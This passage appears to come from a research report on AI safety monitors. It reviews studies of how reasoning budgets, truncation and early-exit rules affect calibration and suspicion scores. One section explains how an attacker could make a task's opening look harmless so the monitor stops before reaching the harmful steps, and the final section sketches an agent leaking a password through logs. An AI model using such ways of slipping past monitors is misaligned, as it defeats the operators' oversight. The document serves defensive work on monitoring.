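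To measure overconfidence, they scored the labels from 0 for "low" to 3 for "very high" and compared the model's average with the scientists'. Gemini's average was 6% too high with no reasoning and 21.3% too high at 384 tokens. On a second task, guessing how strongly an international cancer agency had classified substances as hazards, the excess grew from 15.6% with no reasoning to 35.6% at 320 tokens.

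Accuracy on the climate statements was 41.7% with no reasoning, rose to 45.0% with a budget of 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum budget. With 300 statements, each figure has a standard error of almost 3 points, so the early rise could easily be chance. The later drop is more convincing, but Lacombe and colleagues tried many budgets, and the highest and lowest of many results will differ somewhat even if the budget has no effect.

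The large budgets are also hard to interpret because a model may not use all the tokens it is allowed. In *TimeStampEval* (2025), a model used about 600 to 850 tokens with budgets ranging from 1,000 to 20,000. Operators should therefore record how much reasoning a monitor actually does before they attribute a change in its scores to the budget.

### Why the results differ

Podolak and Verma found most of their improvement between zero and 500 tokens, the same range in which Lacombe and colleagues found overconfidence growing. The results therefore can't be reconciled by supposing that a little reasoning helps, a lot hurts, and the experiments tested different amounts.

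Another partial explanation is that Gemini lacked the knowledge it needed, so reasoning could only add unsupported argument. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could search the web, its accuracy on the climate labels rose to 88.3%. But missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because R1-Distill-Qwen also lacked the knowledge to answer about half the factual questions, and its confidence still became more informative.

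The best explanation is that the experiments measured different things. The climate experiment tested whether Gemini could identify the confidence level scientists had given a finding. It didn't measure Gemini's confidence in its own answers, so it can't contradict the other two experiments. Suppose scientists gave a finding about rainfall "medium confidence" and Gemini answered "high". That answer overestimates the strength of the science, but Gemini might have assigned it only a 40% chance of being right, in which case it was not overconfident in the sense that matters for calibration.

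The experiment is still relevant to monitors, because a suspicion score is also a judgement about a case. Gemini's average judgement shifted considerably when only the budget changed, so suspicion scores could shift too. The experiment doesn't show which direction they would move, because Gemini's reasoning made scientific findings look better supported, whereas reasoning about an agent's command could make the command look more suspicious or more innocent.

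Differences in what researchers measured don't explain every conflicting result. For example, Mei and colleagues did ask models about their own answers and found that deeper reasoning increased overconfidence.

Hiremath and Hiremath also asked about the model's own answers, but they reported better calibration with more reasoning. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 47 trick questions, with instructions that ranged from answering directly to exploring several approaches. They reported the worst ECE, 0.104, for brief reasoning and the best, 0.015, for the most thorough. These values can't be right if they describe the same answers as the rest of the results. ECE can never be smaller than the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy, because overconfidence in one group of answers can cancel underconfidence in another in the averages, but not in the ECE. They reported a difference of 0.245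 for thorough reasoning, so the ECE must be at least that large.

Accuracy was 74% with thorough reasoning and 46% with none, while average confidence fell only from about 98% to 95%. The unadjusted monitor in the worked example above shows the same pattern, but less extreme. The evidence is weak because only 42% of the responses contained a usable answer and confidence, and the model may have left out the number more often when its confidence was low.

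### Stated confidence and token-based scores

How the operator measures a model's confidence may matter more than how long the model reasons. Welch, Konuk and Smith (*The Cost of Reasoning*, 2026) asked models questions about images and compared several confidence scores on the same questions. They measured how well each score ranked the answers, where 1 means that discarding the least confident answers first removes errors as fast as possible and 0 means that it works no better than discarding answers at random. The table gives their results for Qwen3-VL-8B on a set of visual maths problems.

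| Source of the confidence score | No reasoning | Prompted to reason | Version trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if the answer is correct | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Agreement among ten runs | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

Accuracy rose from 64% to 70% with prompted reasoning and to 80% in the version trained to reason. Across these three conditions, the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer stopped being a useful sign of whether the answer was correct, while agreement between runs became a much more useful one.

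According to Welch and colleagues, this happens because the model's reasoning has usually settled on an answer before the model gives it. The words of the answer then follow almost automatically, so their probability is high whether the answer is right or wrong. To test this, they replaced every mention of the final answer in the reasoning with a blank and recalculated the probabilities. On a set of general questions about images, the ranking score recovered from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 it had without any reasoning. Blanking the same number of random words raised it only to 0.21.

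Longer reasoning went with lower confidence on every type of score, probably because harder questions take longer, so length did not cause the overconfidence. This doesn't fit the lock-in model's first proposition, that confidence rises with the length of the text, but it fits the broader worry that reasoning can make a model too sure of a wrong answer.

These results mean that the same cut could have opposite effects on two monitors built from the same model. Turning reasoning off probably makes confidence stated in words or numbers worse at identifying the monitor's mistakes, but it may make a token-based score better at identifying them, even though the monitor makes more mistakes. Guard models often return token-based scores. Most answers in this experiment were longer than a single "safe" or "unsafe", but the mechanism should apply to those labels too.

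Measuring agreement between runs takes the most compute. An operator who wants to keep the reasoning could check agreement only in the few cases where a wrong verdict would have serious consequences. On a set of pet photographs, however, reasoning didn't improve accuracy and made agreement less informative, with the ranking score falling from 0.53 to 0.26.

### Results on newer models

In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model first estimated its chance of solving a problem without attempting it, then solved it with step-by-step reasoning, and finally estimated the chance that its answer was right. GPT-5.4's later estimates had a lower ECE than its first ones on maths (0.315 against 0.381) and logic puzzles (0.286 against 0.483), with no real difference on trivia. Claude's ECE on maths fell from 0.188 to 0.108, and its first estimates on maths had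 ranked the problems no better than chance. On logic puzzles, however, Claude's later estimates were worse, with ECE rising from 0.341 to 0.472 and AUROC falling from 0.767 to 0.695.

*CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence before reasoning is about whether the model can solve the question, while confidence afterwards is about whether a particular answer is correct. The first estimate is therefore not quite the confidence of a model with its reasoning turned off. Kale's experiment is closer to the situation where an operator must decide whether a case deserves a longer look, based on what the monitor predicts before doing any work. On this evidence, the monitor's prediction would be a poor basis for that decision.

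Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) varied the reasoning setting in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*. They asked nine reasoning models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to estimate 400 statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. For each statistic, the models also gave a range that they were 95% sure contained the true value. The ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and setting.

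Across all the models, low, medium and high reasoning effort made no significant difference to how often the models' ranges contained the truth, even though the ranges were somewhat wider at higher effort. These questions mostly test what a model remembers, so they may show less benefit from reasoning than a monitor's cases would. For an operator in a similar position, lower effort would do little harm to calibration, but only because calibration was already very poor. Hobor and colleagues were able to correct most of the problem afterwards by using questions with known answers to work out how much to widen each model's ranges at each effort setting.

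At the lowest budget, 2,000 reasoning tokens, DeepSeek's model gave no valid answer to 88.8% of the questions because it used up the budget before answering. At 16,000 tokens it answered them all. Gemini 3 Pro skipped about a fifth of the questions at low effort, and since those tended to be the harder ones, its remaining answers looked better than its answers at high effort. An operator who compares two budgets should therefore use the same cases for both and count missing verdicts as failures. The pipeline also needs a rule for missing verdicts, because if it allows the action by default, the cases that need the most reasoning are most likely to go unchecked.

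## Confidence when reasoning is stopped partway

An operator can avoid ending up without a verdict by making the model answer as soon as its budget runs out. With an early-exit rule, the operator requests an answer at several points and stops the reasoning once continuing seems unlikely to help. Researchers have tested these methods on models that solve maths problems, answer exam questions or search the web, but hardly at all on models that judge whether something is harmful.

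### How truncation works

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, use a typical procedure:

1. Let the model reason for a set number of tokens, then pause it.
2. Append the marker that normally ends its reasoning, followed by the words "Final answer:".
3. Let it write a short provisional answer, always taking the likeliest next token.
4. Average the probabilities it gave to those tokens (on a log scale). This is the confidence in the provisional answer.
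5. If the confidence is high enough, return the answer. If not, discard it and resume the reasoning where it paused.

With a monitor, the provisional answer is a verdict, and step 4 gives a token-based score.

In one of their examples, Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162. The question is how old Allen will be in ten years. Qwen3-32B reasoned for 1,060 tokens and got the right answer, 109. Its provisional answers were 99 after no reasoning and after 128 tokens, 112 after 256, 119 after 384, and 109 from 512 onwards. Stopping at 512 tokens would have given the same answer with less than half the tokens. But a rule that stops when two answers in a row agree would have returned 99, which is Allen's age today, because the first two answers left out the last step of adding ten years.

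A model told it has 200 tokens can check the most important thing first and leave room for a conclusion, but a truncated model reasons as if it had no limit, so the cut can fall in the middle of a calculation. The marker appended to end the reasoning may also distort the answer. In training, that marker came after finished reasoning, so the model answers as if it had reached a conclusion.

Dong and colleagues compared truncation with AdaptThink, a 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had fine-tuned to choose how much to reason. On two sets of maths problems, AdaptThink used 36% and 56% fewer tokens than the model it came from and was slightly more accurate. The best truncation rules cut the original model's token use by only 20% and 25%, and lowered its accuracy by two to three points. On MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, truncation saved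 more tokens, and AdaptThink got wrong 9.5% of the questions that the original model had got right. Training a monitor to reason briefly may therefore work better than cutting it off, but an operator would have to check this on the monitor's own cases.

Forcing a model to give a short answer can lower its accuracy even when its reasoning is complete. Two of the models Dong and colleagues tested reasoned for fewer than 200 tokens on simple arithmetic problems and worked out the rest in their written reply. Making them answer immediately lowered their accuracy by 6 and 13 points. A monitor that normally explains its verdict before giving the label could lose accuracy in the same way.

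### What the provisional score is worth

Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models' calibration mostly improves over the chain of thought, so confidence scores from early in the chain should be the least reliable. Early-exit rules still have to use those scores to decide whether to stop.

DEER, one of the best-known early-exit methods, asks for a trial answer when the model writes a word such as "Wait", and uses the answer's probability to decide whether to stop. Qwen3 models turned out to be overconfident, so DEER also requires them to write the end-of-reasoning marker unprompted after the trial answer. Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Thinking Enough?*, tested each condition alone on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. Stopping based on the trial answer's confidence alone was less accurate than stopping based on the marker alone or requiring both.

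So whether the model would have stopped by itself is informative, and an operator who simply appends the end-of-reasoning marker loses that information. An operator with access to the logits could record how likely the model was to end its reasoning at the cutoff, and treat the verdict as provisional if this was unlikely.

Xiang and colleagues' method copies the question and the reasoning so far into a fresh prompt and asks the same model to score, from 0 to 100, whether the reasoning is sufficient. The model stops reasoning only if the score is 100. With this method, Qwen3-14B solved 95.0% of MATH-500 using about 2,250 tokens per problem, compared with 95.4% and 4,500 tokens without it. When the model scored its reasoning from inside the chain instead, it solved 94.2% and used about 3,250 tokens. The accuracy difference between the two scoring methods is about four problems in 500 and could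 be chance, but the difference in length is substantial. Lower thresholds made the model stop too early and reduced accuracy, so only a score of 100 was useful for deciding when to stop.

The simplest alternative is to ignore confidence and cut every chain after the same number of tokens. Dong and colleagues compared this fixed budget with several early-exit rules across 15 combinations of models and question sets. They tuned each rule so that stopping early would replace a right answer with a wrong one on at most 5% of all questions. Four of the rules each used a single signal, such as the provisional answer's probability or its agreement with earlier answers. In 13 of the 15 combinations, even the best of these four saved fewer tokens than the fixed budget. The model was sometimes confident in a wrong answer that further reasoning would have corrected, so the thresholds had to be so strict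 that the rules rarely stopped the reasoning early.

Dong and colleagues also trained a small classifier on eight features, including confidence, the stability of the answer and the number of tokens used. On average, it saved slightly more than the fixed budget (22.7% against 20.5%). Confidence helped the classifier on maths problems with free-form answers, at least with the Qwen3 models. On the multiple-choice set MMLU-Pro, the classifier saved more for all four models without the confidence features. A monitor's choice between two labels looks more like a multiple-choice question than a maths problem, which is a reason to doubt its early confidence. But the classifier beat the fixed budget on two other multiple-choice sets, which limits the comparison.

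A fixed budget also shortens the longest waits more than the classifier does, which matters when an agent can't act until the monitor has finished. On MMLU-Pro, the slowest tenth of requests took at least 139 seconds with full reasoning, 63 seconds with the classifier and 48 seconds with the fixed budget.

### Reading the answer from activations

An activation probe can follow a model's progress without interrupting it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations up to any point in the reasoning. On MMLU, an easier set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, they stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident. This kept 97% of the model's original performance and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, stopping at 80% confidence also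 kept 97% and saved 50%. The paper's abstract gives different figures, savings of up to 80% and 30%, without naming the thresholds. The probes were well calibrated on both sets, although they were trained only on MMLU questions.

Much of the saving on MMLU comes from cutting reasoning that didn't change the answer. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe was at least 90% confident in the final answer from the first step and never fell below that. In other responses, the probe became highly confident too early. One question asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe's confidence in the Python 2 answer climbed to 90%, and the model didn't account for the version and correct itself until step 38. A rule that stopped the reasoning at 90% confidence would have returned the wrong answer.

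There are two reasons to be careful with the headline result. First, Boppana and colleagues did not compare their probes with a fixed budget, which might also have saved a lot on questions where the answer is there from the start. Second, the result depends on the type of probe. Their probes combine activations from the whole text so far, and simpler ones that read one token at a time performed close to chance. Dong and colleagues tried a simple probe of that kind on Qwen3-8B. It saved about as much as a fixed budget on MATH-500 (14.1% against 13.7%) but much less on MMLU-Pro (18.9% against 31.1%).

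These probes also learn to predict the answer the model will end up giving, whether or not it is right. *TERMINATOR* (Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea with a classifier that detects where the final answer first appears in the reasoning. Stopping there hardly changes accuracy, because the model mostly rechecks its answer after that point. The classifier shortened reasoning by 14% to 55% on average, depending on the question set.

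This may not transfer well to monitors. A maths answer usually appears only after the model has derived it, but a monitor can write "this looks like routine maintenance" in its first sentence. A classifier trained to stop when the final verdict first appears would then stop the monitor after one sentence, before it has checked that verdict.

### Agents judged halfway through a task

Confidence is even less reliable when the work is unfinished. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open models as research agents, which search the web and read pages to answer hard questions. At every step, the agent stated its confidence from 0 to 100. About 31% of the runs succeeded.

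| | Halfway | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 77% | 65% |
| ECE | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| AUROC (successful runs against failed ones) | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Share of failed runs with confidence below 90% | 96% | 76% |
| Share of runs below 90% that failed | 64% | 88% |

Both halfway through and at the end, the ECE is almost exactly the difference between average confidence and the success rate, so the agents were overconfident at nearly every level of confidence. Halfway through, flagging every run with confidence below 90% would have been hardly better than flagging all of them. By the end, the agents were still far too confident, but their confidence had become a good way to tell successes from failures.

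The AUROC was still below 0.70 when 90% of the steps were done, so most of the improvement came at the very end. Combining the scores from several steps, which *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026) proposes for reasoning models, helped only slightly. The best way of combining them raised the halfway AUROC for Li and colleagues' agents from 0.60 to 0.62.

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early scores to agents changing direction. On one set of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one explicit change of approach, with an average of 8.5 changes per run. Confidence at step 10 therefore often applies to a line of search that the agent drops at step 12. Confidence had almost no correlation with success before the last change of direction (below 0.15), but the correlation rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 within five steps after it.

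Coding agents were more predictable. On 89 command-line tasks, the AUROC at the halfway point was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested. They changed direction less often, probably because their commands alter files, which commits them to what they have already done.

A monitor judging harm halfway through a run has the same difficulty as an agent forecasting its own success, because the agent may still do something quite different. A low suspicion score at that point applies, at best, only to the steps so far. The operator needs to score the run again as it continues rather than wait until the end, when the score would be most reliable, because by then a coding agent may have done irreversible damage.

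### Stopping rules with a statistical guarantee

Since the raw scores are unreliable, some researchers use labelled cases to choose a stopping threshold that comes with a guarantee. Both of the methods described here use a procedure called Learn then Test. The operator runs the model to its full budget on a set of calibration cases and works out what each candidate threshold would have done. The candidates go from the most cautious to the boldest. For each one, the operator counts the losses k among n cases and calculates how likely so few losses would be if the true loss rate were exactly the highest acceptable rate, α:

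p = probability that a binomial count with n trials and rate α is at most k

If p is at most 0.05, the candidate passes and the operator tests the next one. The operator stops at the first failure and uses whichever passing candidate needs the least compute. With 95% confidence, that candidate's true loss rate is no higher than α.

For a 5% limit, even a candidate with no losses needs at least 59 calibration cases to pass, because 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05. With 500 cases, a candidate can have at most 16 losses, or 3.2%. The gap between this rate and the 5% limit is a safety margin, which shrinks as the calibration set grows.

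The two methods define a loss differently. Dong and colleagues count a question as lost if the model would have answered it correctly with full reasoning but did not when stopped early, so they need to know the right answers. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Thought calibration*, mainly count cases where the answer at the stopping point differs from the answer at full budget. This doesn't require knowing the right answers, so a monitor's operator could measure it on ordinary traffic by letting some checks run to the end.

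Wu and colleagues trained probes on 500 maths and science questions and calibrated the threshold on 450 more. Their method saved up to 60% of reasoning tokens on questions from the same collection and up to 20% on other question sets. The probe that predicted agreement with the full-budget answer stayed within its error limits when those limits were below 10%, but this is a weak check because there were only 50 test questions. A probe that predicted whether the answer was correct was overconfident, partly because the model could not solve some questions however long it reasoned.

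Neither guarantee covers mistakes the monitor would make even with its full budget. If it would have missed an attack anyway, stopping early on that attack doesn't count as a loss. The guarantees also hold only on average, so they don't make any single score more trustworthy. Dong and colleagues point out that when stopping early makes an answer wrong, that answer looks just like any other.

When harm is rare, neither high accuracy nor a low loss rate over all actions shows that a monitor catches harmful actions. An early-exit rule could make the monitor miss every harmful action it would otherwise have caught and still keep the overall loss rate well below a 5% limit. To get a useful guarantee, the operator has to calculate the loss rate on harmful cases alone. A 5% limit then requires at least 59 labelled harmful cases, and a 1% limit requires at least 299. The operator also needs a separate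 limit on extra false alarms, but the harmless cases needed to test it are easy to collect.

### Changed traffic and deliberate attacks

The guarantee holds only if the cases the model later receives come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. Dong and colleagues tested violations of this condition by calibrating on one question set and using the result on another. The loss rate exceeded the 5% limit in 18 of 44 such transfers with both the fixed budget and the trained classifier. The highest loss rates were 51% with the fixed budget and 45% with the classifier. Most of the failures came from moving to questions that need longer reasoning. A monitor calibrated on short chat messages and then used on long records of agents' work would face a similar shift. Recalibrating on the new questions brought the average loss rate back under the limit in every case.

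Attackers are a harder problem because recalibration assumes that future cases will resemble the new sample. At a 5% loss rate, up to one harmful case in 20 gets through because the monitor stopped early. An attacker who learns what those cases have in common can send only similar ones, and the loss rate on the attacker's traffic could then approach 100%. A likely method is to make the start of a task look clearly harmless, so that the monitor's confidence crosses the threshold before its reasoning reaches the harmful part. Neither team tested inputs designed to mislead the stopping rule, so these experiments don't show how easy such an attack would be.

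Operators also can't detect these losses from the monitor's ordinary output, because a monitor that stops early never produces the verdict that full reasoning would have reached. Dong and colleagues recommend regularly running full reasoning on a labelled sample of traffic. A random sample of a monitor's traffic would contain almost no harmful cases, so the operator would have to add known attacks, including some written to trigger an early stop.

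## How the effect depends on difficulty

A fixed reasoning budget cuts off only long chains of reasoning, and models tend to write their longest chains on hard cases. The budget's effect on a monitor's confidence therefore depends mostly on the hard cases.

### Why length is a poor guide

An operator can't tell how capping a monitor's reasoning would affect its accuracy by comparing long and short chains in its logs, because hard cases both take longer and produce more errors. Suppose a monitor writes 300 tokens on easy cases and gets 98% of them right, and writes 3,000 on hard cases and gets 60% right. Capping its reasoning at 300 tokens might still lower its accuracy on the hard cases to 50%.

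In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning chains went with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence on two sets of hard science questions, especially in DeepSeek-R1. Expected calibration error (ECE) showed no clear trend in chains shorter than about 10,000 tokens. Above that length, it rose modestly in the smaller models but stayed lower in DeepSeek-R1, probably because that model's confidence fell more steeply. Stated confidence therefore contains some information about difficulty, but the result doesn't show how cutting the long chains short would affect confidence.

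Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, found no consistent relationship between reasoning length and confidence. They gave seven models 21,500 multiple-choice questions, added "So, the answer is" to the finished reasoning, and used the probability of the chosen option as the confidence score. The estimated effect of length on this score was close to zero for most models, and its sign varied between models.

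One likely reason is that the confidence scores had little room to vary. The five reasoning models had a rough average confidence of between 93% and 99%, calculated by adding each model's ECE to its accuracy, since all the models were overconfident. Welch and colleagues' explanation also fits, because a model that has already reached an answer in its reasoning gives that answer a high probability however long the reasoning took.

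Ozaki and colleagues mainly studied which phrases in the reasoning go with high confidence. When they told the models to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to it, the models wrote considerably shorter reasoning on the same questions, so the experiment also unintentionally tested the effect of less reasoning. By the same rough estimate, the reasoning models' average confidence changed by 1 to 7 points, rising in two models and falling in three. Ozaki and colleagues conclude that the phrases themselves affect confidence. But telling the models to use more of those phrases also lowered ECE in five of the seven, so the extra instruction may have mattered as much as the phrases.

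Researchers can reduce the confound by comparing several chains that one model wrote for the same question, as *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) does in its analysis of reasoning habits. This holds difficulty fixed, but a chain that happens to start well may still end up both shorter and more accurate, so researchers can measure a budget's effect directly only by changing the budget.

### Changing the depth on easy and hard questions

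Mei and colleagues tested o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high reasoning. OpenAI offers these levels as a setting, and the researchers gave Claude token budgets of about the same size. Their five question sets differed widely in difficulty. The reasoning models they tested got over 90% right on ARC-Challenge (school science) and MMLU, roughly 10 to 20 points less on StrategyQA (questions with unstated intermediate steps) and GPQA (graduate-level science), and under 40% on SimpleQA (obscure facts).

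More reasoning helped most on GPQA, where average accuracy rose by 10.8 points and ECE fell by 5.5 from low to high reasoning. Neither changed much on StrategyQA. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose a little and ECE rose considerably more, so the extra reasoning made the models more confident without making them much more accurate.

They then looked at the questions that a model got wrong at all three reasoning levels. Because every answer is wrong, ECE on these questions equals the model's average confidence. From low to high reasoning, it rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Mei and colleagues conclude that the reasoning reinforced the models' mistakes, as the lock-in model predicts.

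However, an ideal judge would show a similar rise. The monitor in the worked example above is perfectly calibrated at both budgets, yet in the cases it gets wrong at both, its average confidence is 68% at the smaller budget and 73% at the full one. The rise comes from selecting only these cases. This excludes cases where further evidence corrected the verdict, and leaves mostly misleading ones, where further evidence kept pointing the wrong way. The SimpleQA result is better evidence of reinforcement, because it covers both right and wrong answers, and a calibrated judge's ECE would not rise.

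The finding also may not hold for newer models. In Kale's sample of 200 wrong answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, average confidence was generally lower after the model had worked through the problem than before it started. The before and after figures measure slightly different things, but reinforcement would have raised confidence in these wrong answers.

There is stronger evidence that longer reasoning improves accuracy little on SimpleQA. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at higher effort with almost no change in accuracy on factual questions, and that Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than 2%. For most of the 14 models tested, longer reasoning did not reduce the rate of false answers, and in GPT-5 mini the rate rose. But a very small budget did make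 Gemini 2.5 less accurate. It gained over 6% on SimpleQA when its budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, and did not improve further at 2,048.

Zeng and colleagues found a similar split when they compared an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-32B, with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned from long chains of reasoning.

| Question set | Accuracy, ordinary / reasoning | ECE, ordinary / reasoning | AUROC, ordinary / reasoning |
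|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition maths) | 10% / 66% | 0.752 / 0.240 | 0.695 / 0.813 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 39% / 63% | 0.411 / 0.217 | 0.603 / 0.798 |
| SimpleQA | 5% / 7% | 0.623 / 0.702 | 0.615 / 0.611 |

Reasoning improved calibration and ranking where it made the answers much more accurate, but it improved neither on SimpleQA. The reasoning and ordinary models were trained differently, so comparing them is only a loose guide to how a budget cut would affect one of them. The ECE figures for SimpleQA also exclude questions a model declined to answer, and the ordinary model declined far more. On the factual questions both models attempted, they were about equally accurate and the gap in ECE was smaller (0.591 against 0.640).

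Across SimpleQA and another set of factual questions, the ordinary model declined 2,492 questions and the reasoning model only 76. When the reasoning model answered questions that the ordinary model had declined, it was right 3.7% of the time, with an average confidence of about 75%. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 did better than its ordinary counterpart on SimpleQA in both accuracy and ECE, so this weakness may be smaller in larger models. Monitors are often small, though, so an operator who lets a monitor answer "unsure" should check whether it does so less often after a change of model or budget.

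### Questions with a tempting wrong answer

Hiremath and Hiremath wrote 47 trap questions to test the lock-in model. One question is how many days a frog needs to climb a 10-metre wall if it gains 3 metres each day and slides back 2 each night. The answer is 8, because the frog reaches the top on the eighth day before it can slide back, but the tempting answer is 10. These questions resemble a disguised attack more than ordinary trivia does, because their wording suggests the wrong answer.

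Each question was run three times with each of four instructions. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with average confidence calculated from the accuracy and the gap.

| Instruction | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 46% | 95% | 49 |
| Reason in two or three sentences | 73% | 98% | 25 |
| Work step by step | 65% | 99% | 34 |
| Try several approaches and check | 74% | 98% | 25 |

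The gap narrows, widens and narrows again, and Hiremath and Hiremath interpret this kind of uneven pattern as partial support for their theory. They suggest that a short chain of reasoning is long enough to commit the model to a wrong answer but too short to correct it. In one case, the model wrongly inferred from "all A are B" and "all B are C" that all C are A. It was 100% confident both without reasoning and with two or three sentences of reasoning.

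The data are too limited to establish the shape of the path. Only 574 of 1,368 responses contained a usable answer and confidence, or about 115 for each of the five conditions, from at most 47 different questions per condition. Because the three runs of each question are not independent, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 7 points, and the dip from 73% to 65% could easily be chance. The missing responses may also bias the comparison if some instructions led the model to omit its confidence more often than others.

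The larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, ran only with the instruction to answer directly, so we can't tell how its confidence changes with the budget. It was right 82.5% of the time, with a gap of 15.5 points.

Reasoning at all gained the 8B model 28 points between the first row and the last. That gain is too large to be sampling error alone, but the model's confidence barely reflected it.

### Three kinds of case

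These results make more sense if we sort cases by how much reasoning the monitor needs to get them right. A case is easy if the monitor gets it right even with little reasoning, hard but solvable if the monitor needs its full budget, and beyond the monitor if it gets the case wrong at any budget. The same case can be easy for one monitor and beyond another.

The table gives the expected effect of a shorter budget. "Data" means that a question-answering experiment measured the effect on roughly matching questions, and "inference" means that the effect is inferred from other results. No entry comes from a test of safety monitors.

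| Kind of case | Accuracy with a shorter budget | Confidence with a shorter budget |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Hardly changes (data: StrategyQA) | Probably hardly changes (inference) |
| Hard but solvable | Falls, often a lot (data: GPQA, trap questions) | Probably falls, but less than accuracy, so overconfidence grows (inference from accuracy and ECE on GPQA; weak data from the trap questions) |
| Beyond the model | Hardly changes, because it is already very low (data: SimpleQA) | Falls slightly on wrong answers (data: 7 points for o3-mini, 2 for Claude) |

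No question set matches a row exactly. GPQA, for example, contains some questions that are easy for a model and some that it can't solve at all.

The middle row matters most to an operator because a cut makes these verdicts unreliable. On GPQA, going from high to low reasoning lowered accuracy by about 11 points and raised ECE by 5.5. If nearly all of that calibration error was overconfidence, average confidence fell by about 5 points, half as much as accuracy. This is close to the result for the unadjusted monitor in the worked example.

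Models also lose confidence in correct answers when their reasoning budget is cut. *Is That Your Final Answer?* (2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 30 hard competition problems and found that its average confidence in correct answers rose with its reasoning budget. When the model could answer only if its confidence exceeded a strict threshold, it left many problems unanswered at small budgets. After a cut, a monitor with a rule like that would send more correct verdicts to a person, which is safe but costs money.

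In the bottom row, a shorter budget does little damage and may slightly reduce overconfidence. But Mei and colleagues found that most stated confidences on their harder sets were above 85%, so a fall of 2 or 7 points would leave many of the errors above an 80% escalation threshold. More reasoning doesn't help here either, but better information can, as web search did on the climate statements, and so can training. Lacombe and colleagues fine-tuned a model with only 355 million parameters on labelled statements, and it was right 53.7% of the time, against 48.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro without search. For a monitor, the equivalent would be access to more of the agent's records, or training on similar cases.

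The entry for confidence on easy cases is the least certain. On StrategyQA, accuracy and ECE both stayed about the same, which suggests that average confidence did too. But when *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) forced a 1.5-billion-parameter model to keep thinking about school maths and competition problems, the model's output probabilities became more spread out, meaning it was less confident in its output. Cutting unnecessary reasoning could therefore make a small monitor more confident on easy cases.

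The confidence entries apply only to shortened reasoning. Mei and colleagues' lowest setting still allowed some reasoning. When Yoon and colleagues removed it completely, estimated confidence on factual questions rose. Podolak and Verma also removed it, and found that confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones much less well. An operator who turns reasoning off may see confidence rise rather than fall on cases too hard for the model.

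### How an average hides the damage

A monitor's traffic includes all three kinds of case, and changes in one kind can cancel changes in another. The example below uses invented numbers that follow the pattern in the table above. A monitor judges 1,000 cases before and after a budget cut, and the gap is its average confidence minus its accuracy.

| Kind of case | Cases | Accuracy, before / after | Confidence, before / after | Gap in points, before / after |
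|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 99% / 99% | 97% / 96% | −2 / −3 |
| Hard but solvable | 50 | 80% / 60% | 90% / 85% | +10 / +25 |
| Beyond the model | 50 | 0% / 0% | 90% / 84% | +90 / +84 |
| All | 1,000 | 93.1% / 92.1% | 96.3% / 94.9% | +3.2 / +2.8 |

On the hard but solvable cases, the monitor's errors doubled from 10 to 20 and its overconfidence rose from 10 points to 25. The overall figures could still reassure an operator, because total accuracy fell by only one point and the monitor became slightly less overconfident overall. ECE, which doesn't let overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out, would rise from 6.8 points to about 8.2, but an operator could still dismiss that as a small change.

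Real models tend to be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that was underconfident on MATH-500 and overconfident on two harder sets of maths problems, even though its training had rewarded accurate confidence. Psychologists call the same pattern in people the hard-easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* gives a simple explanation. If confidence responds only partly to difficulty, it falls less than accuracy as questions get harder, so overconfidence grows.

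Mei and colleagues' averages also combine opposite results. Across all their question sets, deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration on average, because the gains on sets like GPQA outweighed the losses on SimpleQA. Their paper's headline conclusion, that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident, is also true of the same data. Readers would therefore expect a budget cut to harm calibration everywhere if they saw only the average, but to improve it if they saw only the conclusion.

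### Where subtle harm falls

A request for instructions to build a bomb is an easy case for most monitors. Subtle harm is harder to spot because the monitor has to combine several pieces of evidence that each look harmless alone. Suppose an agent writes a database password into a log file at step 4 and uploads the logs to an outside server at step 60. Developers do each of these things by accident or for good reasons, so the monitor has to connect the two steps to see a theft. It may manage this with its full budget, so the case is hard but solvable. If nothing in the record shows who owns the server, the monitor may be unable to solve the case at any budget.

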